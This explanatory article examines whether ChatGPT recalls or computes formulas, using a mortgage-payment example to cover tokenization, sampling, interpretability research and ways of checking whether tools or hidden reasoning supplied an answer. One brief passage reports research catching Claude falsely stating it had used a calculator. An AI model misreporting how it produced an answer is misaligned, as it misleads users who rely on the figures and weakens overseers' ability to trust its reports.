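# Does ChatGPT Recall or Compute the Formulas It Writes, and How to Tell

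## What it means to recall or to compute a formula

ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of writing to produce text one small piece at a time. Its replies often contain formulas and numbers worked out from them. A user who wants to rely on that mathematics has reason to ask where it came from, because a formula recalled from a textbook may be correct but not fit the problem, and a number recalled from a worked example is no longer right once the figures change.

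Take a loan. A user asks for the monthly payment on 200,000 borrowed at 0.5% interest a month and repaid over 360 months. Suppose the reply gives this formula:

M = P·r(1+r)^n / ((1+r)^n − 1)

Here M is the monthly payment, P the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. ChatGPT then puts in the values and gives a payment of 1,199.10.

This short reply has four parts, which may have different origins. The general formula holds for any loan with a fixed rate and equal payments. The substitution matches the user's words to the letters in the formula, giving 200,000 for P, 360 for n, and 0.005 (0.5% as a decimal) for r. The power, 1.005^360, is about 6.0226 and is the only hard arithmetic in the problem. The final number follows quickly from it, since 200,000 × 0.005 is 1,000 and 1,000 × 6.0226 / 5.0226 is 1,199.10.

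Someone who had never seen the formula could derive it. Each month the debt grows by a factor of (1+r) and then falls by M, so after two months the borrower owes (1+r)²P − (1+r)M − M. After n months the payment terms form a geometric series, and the debt is (1+r)^n·P − M·((1+r)^n − 1)/r. Setting this to zero and solving for M gives the formula. A language model has little need to derive it, because the formula is so widely available. The bank Chase prints it with the same four letters in *Understanding amortized loans and how to calculate mortgage payments* and applies it to a loan of $200,000 at 5% a year.

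The answer has also been published. The Federal Reserve Board's *A Consumer's Guide to Mortgage Financings*, last updated in 2008, uses the same loan, $200,000 over 30 years at 6.0%, and gives the payment as $1,199. Another US government site, MyCreditUnion.gov, gives the same figure in *Mortgage: Refinance or Modification*. Both round to the dollar, but the payment on $100,000 on the same terms, $599.55, is also a common example, and doubling it gives $1,199.10. So a model could state the correct payment without raising 1.005 to any power.

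### How a transformer produces text

The T in GPT stands for transformer, the type of network behind most current chatbots. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two transformers that the company released for anyone to download, and the larger one is a good example.

A transformer works on tokens, which are units of text such as words, parts of words, symbols or short runs of digits. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. For each token in the conversation so far, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, which in these models is a list of 2,880 numbers. The larger model has 36 layers. Each in turn reads the residual stream and adds to it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added.

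Each layer has two kinds of components, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons. Attention heads, 64 per layer in this model, move information from earlier token positions to the current one. When the reply reaches the exponent in the loan calculation, attention can bring in the 360 from the user's question. MLP neurons are in the layer's feed-forward block. A neuron fires when the residual stream matches a pattern learned in training, and it then adds a fixed vector to the stream. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a neuron in the open model Llama3-8B that fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Given "226 − 68 =", it raises the scores of the number tokens in that range, including the correct answer, 158.

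After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which determines how likely that token is to come next. A forward pass is one run of the network from the text so far to these scores. The chosen token is added to the text, and another forward pass begins. The larger gpt-oss model uses only about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights for each token, because every layer has 128 alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token through four of them.

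Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each head and neuron does. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used this stage to teach the models to reason in writing before they answer and to use tools such as a Python interpreter. No programmer enters the loan formula, or even the rules of addition, at any stage.

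### Why "pattern completion or computation" is a false choice

The common question of whether ChatGPT completed a pattern or did a computation has no good answer as worded, because the two overlap. Every token takes a forward pass of billions of multiplications and additions, whether the network is reproducing a sentence it has stored word for word or answering a sum that was not in its training text. Its ability to add or multiply the numbers in a question also consists of patterns in the weights, learned from text.

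A model can combine recall and computation in a single addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total as somewhere near 92. Another uses a memorised entry from the one-digit addition table, "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", to get the last digit, 5. Together they produce 95. In another prompt, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, while also using a shortcut to the same answer.

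Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the four open models they examined did arithmetic mostly with a large collection of simple rules, each of which works for some inputs, rather than with robust algorithms or memorisation. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, studied longer expressions such as 3 + (6 − 2) and called the process "neither purely memory-based nor purely reasoning-based". For some expressions, an intermediate result formed in the later layers and was then replaced by the final one before the model wrote anything.

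Evidence also suggests that recalling and computing differ by degree. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) took the open model OLMo-2 7B and removed parts of its weights that few inputs share. The edited model's recitation of memorised passages fell to between 3% and 16% of the original's level, while its logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106%. Its performance on arithmetic-heavy mathematics fell to 66% to 74%, lower than the 74% to 86% for factual questions it had to answer from memory.

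In this model, arithmetic behaved more like recitation than logic did. The experiment doesn't show why. The model may have memorised the problems, or it may calculate precisely using narrow, specialised parts of its weights that the edit also destroyed. In a word problem about the sheep in three cities, the model wrote the same steps before and after the edit, reaching 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but the original model added these to 260 and the edited one to 220. Since the edit changed the sum but not the plan of the solution, it makes sense to ask separately whether each part of a reply was recalled or computed.

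### Five possible origins

Asking what kind of process produced a given part of the reply, and whether that process would still work for a different loan, is more useful than asking whether the reply is "pattern or computation." There are five candidate processes.

Recall means reproducing a formula or result that training stored more or less whole. Research on memorisation often applies a stricter standard. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a paper on models that write code, gives word-for-word reproduction of training text as a prominent definition. That is too strict for formulas, because the same formula can be written in several ways. Some authors write c where others write M, and some divide through by (1+r)^n and print P·r / (1 − (1+r)^−n). A model trained on all these versions may write a blend that matches none of them exactly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about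 language models, reports that memorisation can work this way, with models patching together partly overlapping passages. In the loan reply, the general formula is the obvious candidate for recall, but the model may also have recalled the result, 1,199.10.

A heuristic is a learned rule that narrows the answer for some inputs, such as "the result ends in 5". For the loan, one rule might be that the payment must exceed the first month's interest of 1,000. Another might be that a thirty-year loan at about 6% costs roughly 6 a month for every 1,000 borrowed, which gives 1,200. Enough of these rules can together produce the right number, and when they fail, the answer will often still look reasonable. The power and the final number could therefore come from heuristics.

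An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a kind, including inputs never seen before. The network would have to carry it out inside its layers, without writing down intermediate results. Subtracting 1 from 6.0226 is easy, but computing 1.005^360 is much harder. An efficient method squares 1.005 eight times to reach 1.005^256, then multiplies the result by three of the smaller powers. Even this takes eleven multiplications of long decimals, which have to fit into the fixed number of layers in a forward pass.

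Written working gets around that limit. The model writes out its intermediate results, and each forward pass can use the text from earlier passes, so a long calculation can spread over as many passes as it needs. For the loan, the model might write that 1.005^12 is about 1.06168 and then raise this to the 30th power in stages. The substitution in the reply is a short example of written working, and a derivation of the formula from the monthly debt would be a longer one. This text may be visible to the user or hidden.

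The last candidate is an external program. The model writes a line of code, a computer runs it, and the result comes back as text. The power and the final number are then as reliable as the code. The model still has to supply the formula, and a program given the yearly rate instead of the monthly one will return a payment that is precise to the cent but wrong.

One reply can combine several of these. A model might recall the formula, copy the user's values into it, calculate the power in Python and do the final division in text. It might also recall $599.55 for the smaller loan, double it, and write out the formula without having used it.

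### Testing behaviour and examining internals

People outside OpenAI can query ChatGPT but cannot inspect its weights, which limits what they can find out. This includes GPT-6, which OpenAI says rolled out worldwide in ChatGPT on October 7, 2026. Published documentation does not make up for this, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than seventy pages but only about one on the model's data and training. The gpt-oss models are an exception because OpenAI released their weights. Ruiz and Patel, in *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, describe them as the company's first such release since 2019, after years of offering its most powerful models through tightly controlled interfaces.

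Outsiders can still test behaviour by changing the question and seeing how the answer changes. They can ask for the monthly payment on a loan of 213,700 at 0.47% a month over 341 months, a case that no textbook is likely to print. If the model gives the correct payment, it probably did not recall it whole. Such tests cannot always distinguish a true algorithm from a fine enough set of heuristics, because the two may differ only on loans that nobody has tried.

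Examining internals means reading the numbers inside the network while it runs, and altering them to see what changes. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the activity that represented Texas and switched on the activity for California, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that an internal step about the state helped produce the answer. A list of correct capitals could not have provided that evidence. However, the method's users report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

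Anthropic's researchers could do this because they have Claude's weights. Anyone can do it with Llama, OLMo or gpt-oss, whose weights are public. Only OpenAI can do it with the models in ChatGPT, so outsiders have to infer how those work from related models. Gpt-oss is fairly closely related, since OpenAI post-trained it with techniques similar to those used for o3, but it dates from August 2025 and is not the model that answers the loan question in ChatGPT today.

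## How ChatGPT writes a formula, token by token

ChatGPT's weights are private, but OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens for the network and turn the network's tokens back into text. Anyone can therefore work out which pieces a formula consists of. The loan formula that a user sees on the screen starts as LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics in which a backslash opens a command. ChatGPT might write it like this:

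`M = P\frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}`

The command `\frac` draws a fraction from the two expressions in curly brackets that follow it. The network produces the characters in the order shown, so it finishes the numerator before it starts the denominator.

### How the tokenizer splits symbols and digits

OpenAI's tokenizers use byte pair encoding. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that this method starts with single bytes, the smallest units of a text file, then merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new symbol, and repeats this thousands of times. Common strings become single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several. The vocabulary is then fixed.

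The same explainer names o200k_base as the tokenizer of GPT-5. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a version with extra tokens to mark the parts of a chat. The company has not confirmed what GPT-6 uses, but the programmer Willison (2026) points to an experiment by William Liu in which seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 gave matching token counts on all 31 test texts. The splits below therefore very probably hold for ChatGPT today.

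Before any merging, a fixed rule cuts the text into pieces, and no token can cross from one piece into the next. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer*, prints the rule for o200k_base. Applied to the loan formula, it gives 18 pieces (␣ stands for a space):

`M | ␣= | ␣P | \frac | {r | ( | 1 | +r | )^ | n | }{( | 1 | +r | )^ | n | - | 1 | }`

The cuts do not follow the formula's mathematical structure. The bracket that opens the numerator shares a piece with r, and the plus sign shares one with the letter after it. Byte pair encoding may leave a piece as several tokens but never joins two pieces, so this 31-character formula takes at least 18 tokens. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token for ordinary English, so 31 characters of prose would take about eight. Writing a formula therefore involves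 more separate choices than writing prose of the same length.

Spacing also changes the tokens. If the fraction comes straight after the equals sign and a space, the rule attaches the backslash to the space and leaves "frac" separate, so the network receives different tokens for the same command. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such changes on 14 small models that were identical except for their tokenizers. Each model answered simple questions in plain text and in altered forms. With LaTeX formatting, the models lost 22% of their accuracy on average, and the one with GPT-4o's tokenizer lost 24%. These models had only about a billion parameters each, so the figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT. However, much larger commercial-scale models were only modestly more robust to the whole range of changes tested.

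For digits the rule is simpler. It takes up to three at a time, starting from the left.

| Text | Pieces |
|---|---|
| 1,199.10 | 1 / , / 199 / . / 10 |
| 1199.10 | 119 / 9 / . / 10 |
| 200,000 | 200 / , / 000 |
| 1.005 | 1 / . / 005 |
| 6.0226 | 6 / . / 022 / 6 |

A comment on the LessWrong forum post *A new class of glitch tokens* reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer has a token for every number up to 999 and none for larger numbers. The payment of 1,199.10 is therefore five tokens. Leaving out the comma changes the first token from 1 to 119.

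The network looks up a vector for each token by the token's identification number, so it has no direct access to the digits inside. These identification numbers don't follow the order of the numbers the tokens represent. According to the same comment, the token for 740 is number 37,779 and the token for 741 is number 47,572. The network has to learn from text that 741 is one more than 740, or that 199 ends in a 9, because the identification numbers don't indicate either fact.

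### From logits to a chosen token

Suppose the reply has reached "M =". A function called softmax now turns the network's logits for the next token into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum in the denominator covers all the tokens. A simplified example has only three possible next tokens. " P", which leads to the formula above, has a logit of 5. " \", which starts a fraction immediately, has a logit of 3. " L", used when the loan is called L, has a logit of 1. Raising e (about 2.718) to these powers gives 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which sum to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

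The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a gap of 2 always makes one token about 7.4 times as likely as another.

The software around the network then picks a token. Chatbots commonly draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, instead of always taking the most likely one. With the figures above, about one reply in eight would open with a fraction. That fraction might be `\frac{Pr}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}`, the other common version of the formula.

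Several settings change the probabilities. The software can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at 0.5 the first token gets 0.98. Willison describes two ways to exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a set number of the most likely candidates, such as 20. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would keep " P" and " \" and drop " L".

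Later forward passes take the chosen token as input, so a single draw can change the rest of the formula. Even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 18 steps, the model would write this exact version in only about 83% of replies.

Most of the alternatives may be harmless, but some make the formula wrong. Near the end of the denominator, after `(1+r)^n`, the model should write a minus sign. If it samples the closing bracket instead, the "−1" is lost, the two powers cancel, and the formula reduces to P·r. The payment becomes 1,000, which covers only the interest, so the loan is never repaid. One wrong token can therefore produce a plausible formula with a plausible result, even when the model would write the correct formula on most other tries. For the same reason, different versions of the formula in two replies are not evidence that the model derived either one.

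### Recall through the MLP layers

Sampling explains how the software chooses among the candidates, but the network first has to give " P" the highest score. For a formula as common as this one, much of that score could come from associations stored in the MLP layers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, set out the standard account, which treats such a layer as a memory of keys and values:

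y = Σ_i σ(x · k_i) v_i

The vector x is the layer's input from the residual stream at the current position. Each neuron i has a key k_i, the pattern it responds to, and a value v_i, the vector it adds to the stream. The dot product x · k_i measures how well the input matches the key, and the function σ converts this score into an activation, which is typically close to zero when the match is poor. The layer's output y is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

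Suppose a layer has two neurons and its input is (1, 2). The neuron with the key (1, 1) gets a match of 3, and the one with the key (−1, 0) gets −1. If σ sets negative matches to zero, the second neuron adds nothing and the layer's output is three times the first neuron's value. In the loan reply, one key might match text about monthly payments that has just reached an equals sign, and the corresponding value might raise the logit of " P". Under this account, many neurons across many layers could each contribute part of the score for each symbol, so a formula would not have to be stored in one place.

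This memory makes up most of a large model. OpenAI counts about 98% of the larger gpt-oss model's parameters in its MLP blocks. Those blocks use a gated version of the equation, in which a second learned pattern scales each activation.

The key-value account comes from work by Geva and colleagues in 2021 and 2022. Since then, researchers have changed the activations and observed the effect on the output. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare sums, Python code and word problems, and found a small set of MLP neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The result shows that these activations are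 enough to change what the model writes, and don't just correlate with the right answer.

That experiment is about calculation. Finding that MLP neurons produced a token does not show whether the model recalled it or worked it out with heuristics, because the same equation describes a neuron that promotes P after a mention of loans and one that promotes every number between 150 and 180. The weight edit by Merullo and colleagues provides closer evidence about recitation, since it erased most memorised passages but spared logical reasoning.

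### Copying the user's values through attention

After writing the general formula, ChatGPT has to replace P, r and n with the user's numbers. It cannot have stored these numbers during training, so attention heads have to copy them from the question.

A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can attend to. These keys and values are computed from the text, unlike those of the MLP layers, which stay fixed after training. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies softmax to get weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds them up, applies one more learned transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream. If nearly all the weight falls on the 360 in the question, the head has in effect copied 360 to the place where the exponent belongs.

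In 2022, Anthropic researchers described the induction head, the best-known copying component. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. Once the reply contains "200", the head can match it to the "200" in the user's question and promote the comma that came next. Choosing the first "200" in the reply is harder, because the user wrote about an amount borrowed and never mentioned P. The network has to link P to the amount borrowed, and then to the number. A reply that first lists "P = 200,000" makes this step easier, because the letter and its value are then next to each other.

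The distance between the question and the formula can also matter. According to OpenAI, every second layer in gpt-oss attends to a window of only 128 tokens, while the layers in between can attend to the whole conversation. If the figures in the question are more than 128 tokens back, the model has to use the full-range layers to retrieve them.

Early evidence that attention moves numbers in this way came from very small networks. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers only on three-digit addition, with each digit as a separate token. In the first layer, attention moved each digit to the position of the digit it had to be added to. The heads only copied digits, and the addition happened because the residual stream still held the digit already at that position. When Kruthoff removed the direct path through the residual stream, accuracy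 fell from 100% to about 13%.

Later work found something similar in full-sized language models. A 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues, cited by Naganna and colleagues, identified a sparse set of attention connections that carry the numbers in a sum to the last position, where the model gives its answer. Those connections were not enough for word problems or code. A loan question is a word problem, so the model probably needs additional components to work out what each number stands for.

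Copying also accounts for only part of the substitution. ChatGPT can copy the 200,000 and the 360 into the formula unchanged, but it has to convert the rate. The user wrote 0.5%, and the formula needs 0.005, whose last token, 005, doesn't appear in the question. ChatGPT also has to add 1 and 0.005 to get 1.005. If a reply has the right loan amount but the wrong rate, ChatGPT may have copied correctly and made a mistake in the conversion.

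### Planning ahead

A network that outputs one token at a time can still have information about how a line will end before it starts the line. Lindsey and colleagues found this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected the rhyme to take shape at the last word.

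The researchers tested whether these features affected what Claude wrote. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed words earlier in the line, so that the sentence led to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they switched on the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For the carrot couplet, the same kind of change had an effect only when made at the line break, not at later tokens. This is good evidence of planning in that model, but the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

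Writing a formula could involve similar planning. A numerator containing r(1+r)^n requires the denominator (1+r)^n − 1, while one containing only r requires 1 − (1+r)^−n. A model could choose a version before it writes the fraction, or it could start the numerator with no plan for the denominator and then use attention to the numerator to write the denominator that matches. Both routes produce the same text, so a well-matched fraction is not evidence of planning. The couplets show that planning is possible, but they do not show that ChatGPT plans its formulas.

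### Why numbers are harder than symbols

The 18 pieces of the formula are the same for every loan, so training can reinforce the same sequence thousands of times. But the payment depends on the amount, rate and term, and most combinations of these have never appeared in print.

ChatGPT writes the leading digits of a sum first, which adds to the difficulty. People who add on paper start at the right, because a carry from one column can change the next. Suppose the borrower also pays 800.90 a month in taxes and insurance, for a total of 2,000.00. If that extra cost were one cent lower, the total would be 1,999.99. Every digit would change, including the first token, which would go from 2 to 1. The network therefore has to account for the last digit before it writes any of the answer.

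For the payment, the first token is 1 and the second is a comma, so the amount must be in the thousands, or possibly the millions. The one-digit first token rules out 119.91, which would begin with 119, and 11,991.00, which would begin with 11. The model needs only a rough sense of the loan's size to get this far, but the third token requires far more precision. A model relying on the rule of thumb that gives 1,200 would favour "200" over "199". That token would be wrong, even though the amount would be off by less than a dollar. Later tokens can't change it, so the model can only correct the error by writing the number again.

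A network can solve this problem by working out carries in advance, since its layers run before each token comes out, and it need not go from right to left as people do on paper. In Kruthoff's small models, one part of the second layer determined where a carry was due and another added it, at all the answer's positions in parallel. Claude also avoids working from right to left when it adds 36 and 59, because it finds the sum's rough size and last digit by separate routes. In Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues could read the answer to a sum from the residual stream at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of the answer. But those answers were whole numbers that fit into one token. The payment takes five tokens, and the middle one depends on a power and a division as well as any carries.

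Grouping digits from the left makes arithmetic even harder. Without a comma, 1199 becomes 119 and 9, while 200 stays whole, so the last digit of 1199 is alone and the last digit of 200 is in a group of three. Commas make the groups line up from the right. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), a blog post, reports an experiment in which adding commas raised accuracy on arithmetic from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. The calculations were the same, so the grouping caused a large share of the errors.

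Both models are now outdated, so those percentages should not be applied to current ones. o200k_base still uses the grouping rule, but newer models can avoid some of its effects by writing out their working. The larger gpt-oss model shows how much this can help. OpenAI tested it without tools on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers below 1,000 and so fit into one token. With the same tokenizer and weights, it scored 50.4% on its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% on its highest, where it writes much longer working before it answers.

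## First check whether a program, a search or hidden reasoning supplied it

ChatGPT is a product built around the network, and it can run Python programs, search the web, write long reasoning that users see only in summary, and send a question to a different model. Any of these can supply part of the loan reply. If a Python program returned the 1,199.10, the number doesn't show that the network can raise 1.005 to the 360th power, so this check comes before any test of the network.

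The check should start in a new chat, because ChatGPT can copy a formula or a number from anything earlier in a conversation. The user should also note the plan and the thinking level. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users can choose from five thinking levels, which are Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. GPT-6 Sol handles every level except Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra. In accounts that have the GPT-6.2 update, the newer model handles Instant through Extra High. For free accounts, the help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Luna, so a free user can't be sure which one answered.

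### Python

ChatGPT writes and runs Python code for "some data-analysis tasks", according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. A loan question may or may not count as one. After such an analysis, a "View analysis" button at the end of the reply opens the code, as Coursera explains in its guide to the feature. For the loan, the code might be:

```
P, r, n = 200000, 0.005, 360
M = P * r * (1 + r)**n / ((1 + r)**n - 1)
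print(round(M, 2))
```

This prints 1199.1, since Python drops the final zero. If the panel shows this code and output, the program did the arithmetic, including calculating the power. But the model chose the formula, converted 0.5% to 0.005 and wrote the code, and Python checks none of that. OpenAI advises users to review the code and its assumptions before relying on a result. Users should also check that the code does the calculation, because a program containing only `print(1199.10)` displays a number the model had already written.

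Many correct decimal places suggest a program but do not prove one. The payment to five places is 1,199.10105, which takes much more precise arithmetic than the rounded figure. But this loan is such a common example that the longer figure may have been in the training text, and a model can also do long multiplication by writing out its working. A typical computer rounding error is not proof either. Python gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, but so many web pages discuss this result that a model could recall it. An answer with only two decimal places could still come from a program, since the code above rounds its answer.

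Without a record of the call, a statement such as "I used a calculator" doesn't prove that a program ran, because the model can write that sentence either way. Lindsey and colleagues caught Claude making this claim falsely. A block of Python in the body of the reply doesn't prove it either, even with "Output: 1199.10" underneath, because ChatGPT can write both as ordinary text without running anything.

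To make a program run, a user can ask for "the python tool". OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a page for developers, recommends this wording because it is the name the model recognizes. Preventing a run is harder, because OpenAI's help page on data analysis gives no switch for Python in an ordinary chat, and the model may not follow an instruction such as "don't use any tools". A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user configures, is more reliable because it has separate settings for web search and "Code Interpreter & Data Analysis", and the user can leave both off. Leaving them off is stronger evidence that Python did not run than a missing button in an ordinary chat, since OpenAI does not promise that every Python run leaves a button.

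### Web search and ready-made calculators

ChatGPT may also search the web without being asked when a question "would benefit from current information", according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. A question about today's mortgage rates is more likely to trigger a search than one that gives the rate. The signs of a search are citations in the text and a Sources button, which opens a list of the cited pages and other relevant links.

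A citation shows that ChatGPT found a page, but not that the formula came from it. The user has to open the page to see whether it contains the formula. If it does, as Chase's explainer does, ChatGPT may have copied the formula from it, or recalled the formula and cited a page that agrees. If the page gives only current interest rates, the formula came from somewhere else.

A missing citation is weak evidence that ChatGPT didn't search, because OpenAI says only that replies based on a search "may include" citations. Switching search off is a better way to rule it out. A Guideflow tutorial gives the path as Settings, Personalization, Advanced, Web search. The Decoder's *How to turn off ChatGPT's default web search* gives an older path, so the switch may move again. To request a search, the user can type "/" in the message box and select Search.

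ChatGPT's Python environment for data analysis cannot make web requests, so a program there cannot have looked up the payment. But the model can copy a figure from a search result into its code, which is another reason to read the code.

ChatGPT can also put a working calculator in its reply, using a feature called Intelligent UI that was introduced with GPT-6. If the payment appears in such a calculator and changes when the user enters a new loan amount, the calculator's code probably produced it. In March, OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced interactive panels for more than 70 topics, where users can change a formula's variables and see the effect. One topic is compound interest, whose growth factor, (1+r)^n, also appears in the loan formula. If OpenAI prepared a panel's formula in advance, its appearance there is no evidence of what the model can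 recall or derive. Users can turn off "Layout and visuals" in the web settings to see fewer of these elements, but OpenAI warns that some may still appear.

### Hidden reasoning and changes of model

OpenAI says ChatGPT's reasoning models can produce "a long internal chain of thought" before they answer. According to its developer guide, this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The model may therefore have written pages of working before giving a reply that contains only a formula and a number.

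Users don't see those pages. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that the company shows only summaries of the reasoning, for safety. A summary can leave out the steps that matter here. The developer guide's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, describes the answer as well known and is then mostly about how brief the reply should be. A summary for the loan might likewise mention "the standard payment formula" without showing whether the model recalled the formula, derived it or checked it on a smaller case.

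A reasoning summary is therefore good evidence that the model wrote some working before it answered, but not a reliable record of what that working contained. A user who wants to read unedited working on the loan problem can run one of the gpt-oss models, which provide their full reasoning text, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes. Even the full text might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

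The missing summary is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT has sometimes set the amount of reasoning automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router that sent each question to a fast model or a reasoning model, based on factors such as the question's complexity, the need for tools, and phrases like "think hard about this". With GPT-5.5, Instant could still switch to the reasoning model, and OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might not show a trace of the reasoning when it was brief. A user could therefore get an answer that relied on reasoning without seeing any sign of it.

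How far this still applies depends on the plan. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* told Plus and Pro subscribers that Instant would not switch to a higher level for complex requests or when asked to "think harder", though it could still switch for safety reasons. The late November version omits this assurance, but describes a Business account setting called "Higher intelligence" that controls whether ChatGPT uses additional thinking while the user has Instant selected. Someone testing from a Business account should turn it off first. Even when Instant is selected and no summary appears, OpenAI's help pages don't establish that the model did no hidden reasoning.

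The model can also change. When a user reaches a limit on thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium once the weekly allowance runs out. In Enterprise accounts with GPT-5.5, OpenAI let administrators redirect automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini. If two replies to the same loan question differ, the cause may therefore be a change of model rather than anything about the formula.

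GPT-6 can begin answering while it continues to think or use tools, so the formula at the top of a reply may have appeared before a program ran, and the payment further down may have come after it. On the Pro level, several agents, each a separate run of the model, can also work on parts of a task in parallel. OpenAI says users can open the completed tasks to see what each agent did, so a calculation may be recorded there and not in the main reply.

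### Isolating the model through the API

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by using OpenAI's API, a service that lets their own software send requests to a model. The request specifies the model, the tools it may use and how much it should reason. A minimal test of the loan question looks like this:

```
{
  "model": "gpt-5.5",
  "reasoning": {"effort": "none"},
  "input": "What is the monthly payment on a loan of
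            200,000 at 0.5% a month over 360 months?
            Reply with the number only."
}
```

The request lists no tools, so the model has no Python and no search. The effort setting of "none" switches off hidden reasoning, and the last sentence of the prompt discourages the model from showing its steps. If the model replies with only 1,199.10, the network produced the number within the few forward passes needed to write it. It could have used recall, heuristics or an algorithm, and the tester can change the figures to find out more. If the model writes out its steps anyway, the test has failed and the tester should discard that reply.

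The API response also shows whether the model used hidden reasoning or Python. According to OpenAI, each response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens, even though their text stays hidden. A count of zero is much better evidence that the model did no hidden reasoning than a missing summary in ChatGPT. If a developer allows Python, each run appears in the output as an item called `code_interpreter_call`. *ResponseCodeInterpreterToolCall*, in the documentation for LangChain, a software library that works with the API, says this item contains the code, its outputs and a status such as "completed" or "failed". The code or outputs can be missing. Without the outputs, the item still shows that the model called Python, but not what Python returned.

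This makes it possible to measure what each part contributes. A tester could take an unusual loan of 213,700 at 0.47% a month over 341 months, whose monthly payment is 1,258.81, and send the question many times under each of three conditions. The first gives the model no tools and no reasoning, and the second gives it high reasoning effort but still no tools. The third sets `tool_choice` to "required" and lists Python as the only tool, so the model has to use it. If the model fails in the first condition and succeeds in the second, it probably needs written working to get the answer. If it succeeds only in the third, it needs the program. Any errors that remain with Python are probably in the formula or the values the model put in the code.

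Each question should go in a separate request with no earlier messages. By default, GPT-5.6 models reuse available hidden reasoning from earlier turns, so a payment worked out in one turn could supply the answer in the next.

This test works best with reasoning turned off, but OpenAI's newest models don't allow that. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol all reject a reasoning effort of "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol also rejects the next setting, "minimal". The request above uses GPT-5.5 because it accepts "none", although the developer guide recommends that setting only when "low" is too slow. With the newer models, a tester can choose the lowest available setting and check the reasoning token count. OpenAI says its models use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks, so some replies may have a count of zero, and only those are comparable with the GPT-5.5 test.

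An API result also shows only what a model can do under the tester's settings, not what ChatGPT did in a particular reply. OpenAI does not say in its help pages which API effort setting corresponds to Instant, and ChatGPT may give the model different instructions and tools. Even if GPT-5.5 gets the payment right through the API with no help, ChatGPT may have used Python for the reply the user saw.

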